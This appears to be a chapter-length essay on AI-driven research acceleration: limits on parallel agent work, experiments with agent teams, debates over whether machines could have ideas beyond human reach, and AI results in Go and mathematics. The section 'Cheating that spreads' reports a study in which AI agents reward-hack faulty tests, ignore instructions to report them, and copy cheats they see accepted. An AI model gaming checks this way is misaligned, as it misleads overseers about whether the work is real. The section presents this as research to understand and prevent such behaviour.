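Trammell proposes that at any moment there is a limit to how much research people or machines can usefully do in parallel. The limit depends on the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining the work, which he calls parallelization technology. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If current methods can keep only 50,000 researchers usefully busy, the next 50,000 add nothing until the methods improve. Trammell thinks researchers have usually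 been scarcer, so the limit has had little effect so far. Automated research could quickly make it matter more.

What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as the standard models predict |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but more slowly than research inputs | There is still an explosion, but a slower one |
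| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

AI researchers could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips they had. In Trammell's extreme example, a model with 10 trillion parameters, each storing a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many for any physical device to store. Researchers have to choose their experiments, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

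A better reply is that AI could raise the ceiling. Trammell agrees that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education, so switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the ceiling. But the jump would be finite, and research into raising the ceiling further would have its own ceiling.

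Some evidence suggests that coordination is improving. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate, whereas many earlier teams relied on elaborate prompts. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, worked on shared files and still got most of their changes in. However, all the games were bad, so better coordination did not yet produce a better result.

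Another reply is that operators can use faster copies instead of more of them. If nothing else limits the work, making every researcher ten times as fast makes research ten times as fast, while hiring ten times as many makes it only five times as fast at λ = 0.7. By Steinhardt's rule, an operator must give up k³ copies to run one that is k² times as fast. With the penalty included, this trade multiplies the pace of research by k^(2 − 3λ), which is a gain whenever λ is below two thirds. With k = 5, research goes 2.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5 but about 15% slower if λ is 0.7. So the worse the penalty (the lower λ is), the more an operator gains by running fewer, faster copies. Faster copies would still have to wait for experiments, and Trammell notes that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the experiments.

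The penalty and the ceiling don't account for improvements in the researchers themselves. Each copy could get better at judging which experiments to run, and developers could make copies that think differently from one another. Trammell considers the current lack of variety a severe limitation, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so he expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

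### Tests of agent teams

Whether a team beats a single agent depends partly on what the experimenter holds fixed. If total computation is fixed, each member of a larger team gets less of it, but if the deadline is fixed instead, a larger team gets more computation in total.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, with the computing budget held fixed, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The ranges below cover four ways of organising a team.

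| Task | Single agent's success rate | Teams' success rate relative to the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Office tasks | 63% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Fixing software | 52% | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% to 70% lower |

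Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps, while a team that split the recipe lookup, inventory check and crafting among three agents used up its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb, because their full statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Checking also mattered, as teams whose members worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, succeeded 37% of the time across all tasks, against 47% for single agents.

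In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed limit of six hours to rebuild a large existing program from scratch without internet access. Across five such programs, one agent passed an average of 19% of the tests, 8 agents passed 21%, 32 passed 27% and 128 passed 29%. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, one agent scored 34% and 128 scored 51%, but 1,024 scored only 55%. The agents claimed tasks on a shared record, without a central manager, and in the largest group some came to specialise in merging other agents' code.

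These runs also give a rough estimate of λ. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while 8 agents first reached that level at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is well below 0.7, but it comes from one task with widely spaced checks, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

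Searching for security flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects, then compared them with independent agents that each had a fixed area to search. In the areas both methods covered, they found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperation changed which flaws the agents found more than it changed their efficiency.

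Results on open-ended research are more mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but no better on the fourth, a test of automated research on a small language model. On most tasks the improvement levelled off as the sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. Teams did better when their members periodically discarded their session history.

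Sharing findings can even make results worse. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising agents that try to speed up small programs for AI chips. Agents that shared findings and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those of agents working independently, and up to 34% less time than those of agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles. Because 34% is more than 28%, sharing alone must have produced slower programs than working independently in at least one case. One likely reason is that the agents all took up the same promising idea too early.

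Coordination need not take much compute. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that advised the others used at most 0.51% of the tokens, compared with 8% to 11% for the coordinator in a rival system. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that recorded their failures as well as their successes, which helped them avoid repeating dead ends. The teams outperformed other AI agents that were allowed the same number of experiments.

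According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand agents working at once produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This is the largest team to have produced a major result. It is hard to say how much the team's size helped, because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, and its researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. *Avalon-M1* also reports that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, and that larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing gains.

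### Cheating that spreads

The same shared record that lets agents build on good work can also spread bad work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

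When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. A rejected cheat still shows agents a method that passes the test, and no honest solution passes it.

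Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it already had.

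These results bear on whether copies will catch one another's mistakes. A very large fleet would almost always include an agent willing to cheat first. Even if only one in ten thousand would, a fleet of a million would contain a hundred. Copying agents along with their memories could make cheating more common. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that teams receive warnings before work is accepted.

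Other collectives may not behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule. The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Copies of a model would share its tendencies, so the choice of model could determine whether one bad example spreads to thousands of agents.

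## Whether a machine could have ideas beyond human reach

Even copies that cooperate perfectly might produce only what an enormous number of people would. Aschenbrenner and Vinge, however, think a superintelligence would have ideas that people would not reach. "Not reach" has several meanings, and people who argue about the claim often have different ones in mind.

### What "beyond reach" can mean

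An undiscovered idea is one that nobody has had yet but that a trained person could follow once someone explained it. General relativity was such an idea in 1900. An impractical idea is one that a person could follow only with more effort than anyone can give. An explanation ten billion words long would take about 230 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. An ungraspable idea is one that no person could understand, however long the explanation or good the teacher.

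Most of the argument about technology and growth requires only that machines find ideas people have not yet discovered. A machine could transform medicine even if students could learn every one of its discoveries from a textbook. But an idea shows qualitative superiority only if people would not have found it even with much more time. That is hard to establish, because nobody can rerun history without the machine.

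Aschenbrenner's examples in *Situational Awareness* illustrate different ways that ideas could be beyond human reach. Problems that keep people stuck for decades but look obvious to the machine require ideas that people have not yet discovered. Code that nobody could understand after decades of explanation is impractical for people to learn, which matters mainly for control because they could not check it. He also compares people to high-schoolers stuck on Newtonian physics, but high-schoolers can grow up and learn quantum mechanics. Bostrom's quality superintelligence only has to do tasks that people cannot do in practice, but his comparison with animals, like Vinge's example of a sped-up dog, suggests ideas that people could not grasp at all.

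People can also fail to recognise a good idea that they could easily learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have known that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. A few physics lessons would have taught them enough to understand the design.

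### Apes, people and evolution

The usual evidence that minds can differ in kind is the gap between humans and other apes. Aschenbrenner writes that humans are much smarter than other animals despite having similar numbers of neurons. "Similar" is imprecise, since a human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but that difference is small compared with the difference between using sticks to catch termites and landing on the Moon.

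But part of that difference comes from culture. No human could reach the Moon without thousands of years of other people's work. Perhaps a modest change in the brain let our ancestors accumulate knowledge, and everything else followed from that. If so, the comparison shows that a small change in design can have huge effects, but it doesn't show that another such change is possible.

Aschenbrenner also points to the wide range of ability among people, whose brains differ only slightly. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, disputes that brains explain the range. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he attributes it to what people have learned and wanted to learn, except in cases of brain damage. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that parents might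 be responding to some shared trait of the twins that no researcher has identified. Patel found that less plausible than a difference in brains, and the unknown trait would need a large effect to explain the correlation.

The argument about machines doesn't depend on who is right. If the difference between an average person and a great physicist lies in their mental software, developers should be able to reproduce and improve that software more easily than neurons. But other physicists soon learn to use most of what great physicists discover. The range of ability among people is therefore evidence that there are ideas people haven't discovered, but hardly any evidence that there are ideas they couldn't understand.

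The brain also evolved under narrow conditions, since it had to fit inside a skull and help its owner survive in small groups. *Superintelligence 5* lists Bostrom's estimates that digital components can run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Those advantages are quantitative. A more interesting possibility is dedicated circuits or software for subjects where people depend on slow general reasoning. People recognise a face at a glance because a large part of the brain specialises in vision, but they have nothing comparable for algebra or protein chemistry. A mind that saw algebraic structure as easily as people see faces might notice things that no mathematician would think to look for.

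MIRI also points out in its reply that natural selection never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet engineers build both. Minds better than ours may likewise be possible, although this doesn't show how to build one.

### Measures with no ceiling at human level

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one reasoner can be more general than another. A very narrow rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It does well with one particular biased coin and badly with most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

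(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so after four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. Within a few hundred flips it does about as well as the narrow rule on that rule's own coin, and it adapts to other coins too. But if the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. A still more general reasoner would find any pattern that a short program can generate, including many that a person would miss.

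The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this idea from prediction to action. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, each with its own task. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

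Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, explain that AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones higher probability. It updates those probabilities as observations come in and picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. The definition gives no reason for performance to stop at the human level.

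Nobody can build AIXI, though, because no computer can calculate its choices or even the score. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. The scale extends beyond human intelligence, but it doesn't show how far beyond a physical machine could get.

The score also does not separate quality from quantity. It depends only on which actions an agent chooses, not on how long it takes to choose them. A person with endless time and paper who worked through an approximation of AIXI by hand would score as well as a machine running the same program.

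### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch uses that equivalence to argue that no idea is beyond human understanding. He told Patel that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that if a machine thinks faster or remembers more, people can use the same technology to extend their own brains. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special brain part needed for such concepts would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial substitute could do its job in a human head. He concludes that people are "universal explainers" and that machines could not understand any kind of thing that people cannot.

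David Deutsch sees no second step up like the one that separated humans from apes, because a mind that can already explain anything explainable has no further range to gain. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he says that AI will arrive through a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful.

The qualification "apart from speed and memory" is a large one. GPT-5 probably needs at least 100 billion operations for each token. Someone who did one operation a second with pen and paper, never sleeping, would need about 3,200 years per token and 1.3 million years for a page of text. Even then, the person might have no idea what the page was about, because running a program that solves a problem doesn't require understanding the solution.

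*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) criticizes Deutsch's view by comparing it to calling all computers equally capable because each could run any program if it had unlimited memory. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that limited memory in effect limits which theories a person can entertain, and that people may also have built-in mental structures they cannot erase and replace.

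Deutsch's best answer is that good explanations are short. Students learn in a term what took physicists centuries to work out, and notation lets them handle ideas too large to hold in mind at once. But that works only where a short explanation exists. Genewein and colleagues note that few strings of data can be compressed at all, and the rest have to be memorised. The physical world has been very compressible so far, but nobody knows whether the same is true of, say, the best treatment for a disease that depends on thousands of interacting genes.

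His own remarks about apes also weaken the conclusion. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect, and that doing so would be immoral because it would create a person in a deficient brain. In that sense, quantum mechanics is not beyond apes either. Deutsch would say that an ape needs a new program, while a person needs only to learn. But whether learning is always enough for a person is the point in dispute, and nobody knows how to test it for ideas that no one has had.

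Deutsch gives a serious reason to doubt that any ideas are beyond human understanding. He doesn't deny that some ideas are undiscovered or impractical for people with the brains they have, and the argument about technology depends only on ideas of that kind.

### Chollet on situation and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet argues against the idea of general intelligence. In his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls intelligence "situational". He argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that the environment currently limits us more than the brain does.

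Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. After a million heads in a row, another head is far more likely than a tail. A reasoner that expects patterns will do well almost anywhere in a world that has them. Chollet also doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. Yudkowsky responds that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

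Children who grow up without human contact never acquire language, which Chollet takes as evidence that much of our intelligence lies in our civilisation. MIRI replies that our ancestors nearly always grew up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop alone. In any case, a language model's training data contain much of what civilisation has written down, so if culture is what makes people intelligent, the model already has a large share of it. It may lack the part that people learn by handling things and running experiments, but that is more a reason to expect slower progress than to think new ideas impossible.

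Mind Matters (2018) also quotes Chollet's argument that none of the billions of human brains has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. In 1900, one could have used the same argument to claim that no brain could design an aeroplane. Hardly any of those billions of people tried to design a greater intelligence, and most who did lacked computers.

Chollet has since compared intelligence to the roundness of a ball. He calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improvements beyond some point are marginal. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single number like height but calls the rest "mostly wrong". Theory supports Chollet's claim that a bound exists. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable environments, so no reasoner can learn from data more efficiently. It is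 still an open question whether people are already near the bound, though the ball metaphor assumes they are.

### The abstraction barrier

The way developers train current systems may also limit them. People spent millennia working out concepts such as force and causality from what they saw and did. Language models receive those concepts ready-made in text, and may be able to recombine them but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation cannot discover basic concepts unless an experiencing agent connects symbols to physical reality.

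*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a similar distinction without relying on that philosophical premise. Combining concepts requires already having them, whereas open-ended intelligence must also invent new ones that make future observations easier to compress. Air pressure is one such concept, since it helps explain pumps, barometers and weather alike.

The philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity help show where the barrier is. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, such as a new move in Go. Transformative creativity produces a new framework, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues say AI's achievements so far arguably belong mainly to the first two levels.

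Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for the third, which asks whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough in secret, so that developers could not prepare for that particular discovery, and give the system only what was known up to that time.

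The researcher Michael Hla has tried something like this on a small scale. He trained his model GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that he trained further to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model at one point concluded that light must consist of separate parts, close to an idea in early quantum theory, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

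These results are weak evidence either way. The prompts had already picked out the experiments that turned out to matter, which was a good part of the original achievement. Modern knowledge can also get into old texts through later editions and notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking historical models about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, since a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests contamination. The same paper lists GPT-1900 at 3.29 billion parameters, about 300 times fewer than Kimi K2.6, so its failures are little guide to what a large model could do.

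Most physicists would have failed Hassabis's test as well. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that an experiment in 1887 found no sign of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide its effect. Einstein instead proposed a new account of space and time. Both men knew of the puzzle, and the experiment alone could not show which of them was right.

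If the barrier is real, systems that learn by acting in the world might overcome it. Programs already teach themselves Go without human examples, though people still supply the rules. New concepts about nature would also have to pass experimental tests, so progress might slow to the pace of laboratory work. Genewein and colleagues add that collectives of AI systems could still far exceed human organisations even if no single system overcame the barrier.

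### Whether quantity can turn into quality

That possibility depends on whether a million fast, average minds would ever produce what one exceptional mind does. If thinking is a search through possible ideas, more minds can search more of them. But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Most improvement comes from a better sense of where to look, and copying an average mind doesn't improve that sense.

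A simple model shows when many average minds can make up for the lack of an exceptional one. Suppose an idea takes several insights, and an average mind has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one, while an exceptional mind has a one-in-two chance. Each attempt takes a year of thinking at human speed, and nobody can tell whether an attempt is on the right track until all the insights are in place. A million average minds running at 50 times human speed make 50 million attempts a year.

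| Insights needed | Yearly chance for one exceptional mind | Yearly chance for the million average minds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Each further insight an idea requires puts the average minds further behind, and beyond some point no realistic number of them can catch up. But if they can recognise each correct insight as it appears and share it, they need only about ten attempts per insight, so an idea that requires twenty insights takes around 200 attempts. Many average minds can therefore replace a brilliant one where partial progress is easy to check, as in a proof that splits into lemmas, but they help much less with a theory that looks wrong until it is complete.

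The model also assumes that every attempt is independent, but copies tend to share errors. If every copy has a blind spot that rules out one necessary insight, as Vinge's dog does, no number of copies will succeed.

History offers only weak evidence on whether more average minds could match rare geniuses, because several explanations fit the same record. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observes that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Other commenters reply that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries, and that a theory like general relativity can be invented only once. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick,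 recalled that a fairly simple experiment won a Nobel Prize, while each later one was much harder. Fame may also be limited, since readers have time for only so many geniuses.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits, such as computational hardness, apply to every mind, however good its ideas. If solving a problem exactly takes 2^n steps, where n is its size, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Perfect chess is similarly out of reach because it would require searching an astronomically large tree of possible games. Logic sets stricter limits. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

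Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 40 days. A superintelligence might forecast much better than any weather service and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

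Other limits come from missing data. Nobody can do better than 50% at predicting a fair coin from its past flips. When two theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, only a new observation can show which is false, though thinking harder may show which is simpler. Making that observation may take months if it involves growing cells or following patients. Physics also sets limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

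None of these limits lies at the human level, and Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits rarely settle practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Chess programs play far better than any person without playing perfectly, and a drug designer doesn't need an exact simulation of every molecule in the body. Solving such problems depends on how good an approximation can be and how much computing it needs. For many of them, the only way to find out may be to build the approximation and run it.

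## New ideas from AI in games and mathematics

Board games and mathematics offer the best evidence on whether AI can have ideas that people missed. Experts in both can tell whether an idea worked and then study what was new in it. Games have the longer record, because professional players have had ten years to learn from programs that beat them.

### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. Professionals often played shoulder hits, but usually one line lower. A shoulder hit on the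 fifth line lets the opponent build solid territory along the fourth, and most players thought that gave away too much.

AlphaGo had first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. The part trained on human games put the chance that a person would play move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search and self-play training favoured it. Some commentators suspected a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

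Professionals later explained that the stone gave up territory along the side in return for influence over the centre, where it supported AlphaGo's other stones. They had ruled out such moves by a rule of thumb, but could follow the reason once they saw one work. People can also find such unlikely moves, because the odds measure how far a move departs from habit. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also given odds of about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

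### What professionals learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. They rated the player's decision as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller. They also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in the records of earlier games.

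The quality of human Go play hardly changed for more than six decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's match. New moves became more common and better, whereas earlier ones had tended not to help. About 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the rest came from moves where the players differed from the program. A Go program judged the quality of play, so players who had learned to play like a program would score better partly for that reason. Even so, the long flat period before 2016 makes the rise hard to explain without AI.

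Go players had to work out the lessons from the programs' moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess from the rules alone. They searched the numbers computed inside its network for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from good alternatives. They kept a pattern only if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it improved that version's moves in other positions of the same kind, and if the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

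Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and then tried new positions built on the same patterns. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each player saw only 12 or 16 positions in each round, so the largest gain was from none of 12 to five of 12, and the smallest was one extra position. The study also had no control group, so practice with difficult puzzles may explain part of the improvement. The results are still some evidence that a machine can hold ideas that are new to the best players in the world, and that those players can learn these ideas from examples.

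### The Unique Games Conjecture

Mathematics allows a harder test than games, because generations of specialists had failed to solve many of its open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards such a proof for as long as he had known her.

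The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each point in a connected network must be given one of k colours. Every link has a rule under which each colour at one end permits exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. Choosing a colour for one point determines all the others through the links, and if two rules clash, the solver tries a different colour for that point. This takes at most k attempts.

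Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a perfect colouring is impossible. He proposed that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from those in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and hardly any expert believes that one exists. Aaronson explains that, if the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find an answer even slightly better than a standard technique provides.

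Proofs of this kind turn a problem already known to be hard into a network of rules. They encode each possible answer as a long string of bits, so that a test can detect a fake by reading only a few of them. Specialists had mostly used two designs, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the AI proof uses neither, and that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics and found it impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a usable statement of what one component does, and Astra assembled it from claims scattered across the paper.

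Moshkovitz also suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. If so, the strange construction is one of several routes, and people might have found another. Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, and two doctoral students had already used a new code of their own to settle a related but weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Some months later, on 11 September, Minzer heard that OpenAI might have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that he and the students posted 95 pages three days later.

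The same release settled another old question, whether L equals BPL. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, enough to hold a few positions in its input. BPL is the class it can solve with as little memory if it may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. The proof shows that the two classes are the same, so coin flips don't let the computer solve any more problems. Aaronson says that nobody seriously doubted this, although a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. Some other results did surprise him, including one showing that a suitable yes-or-no lookup device would let a quantum computer carry out any quantum operation efficiently. He and most colleagues had expected the opposite.

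### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a predictable average rate, but the actual count strays from the prediction by an amount that depends on where the zeta function equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states the hypothesis that all the non-trivial zeros lie on the line where a coordinate called the real part is 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the error in predicting the number of primes up to x has only about half as many digits as x.

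OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It allows zeros off the line but requires their real parts to stay below some fixed number less than 1. The error could then have more than half as many digits as x, but no more than a fixed share below 100%. Before this proof, mathematicians could not rule out that the share approached 100% as x grew. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version.

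Number theorists soon worked through the proof, partly because it builds on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had helped to develop. They had long expected any such proof to require new concepts, but this one did not. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts can therefore fail to solve a problem for generations even when the ideas they need are already in the literature.

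Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The strategy is to show that a zero off the line would have an effect on the primes that does not occur. If a zero had real part 0.6, a certain sum over the primes would deviate from its expected value by amounts that grow like x^0.6 instead of x^0.5. At x = 10^100, those deviations would be ten billion times larger.

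According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, the difficult part is an upper limit on a combination of such sums. The limit is only slightly larger than √x and holds throughout certain stretches of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes. A zero to the right of the line would violate this limit, so there is none, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

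The proof establishes the limit with a chain of about √x theta lifts, which are a standard way of converting one highly symmetric function into another. When x is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts. Claude proposed this length, which astonished Alpöge. The underlying method is older and descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

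Alpöge worked with Claude for months and supplied some of the direction, including the simpler setting that led to the main idea. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, because Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

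### Following the proof

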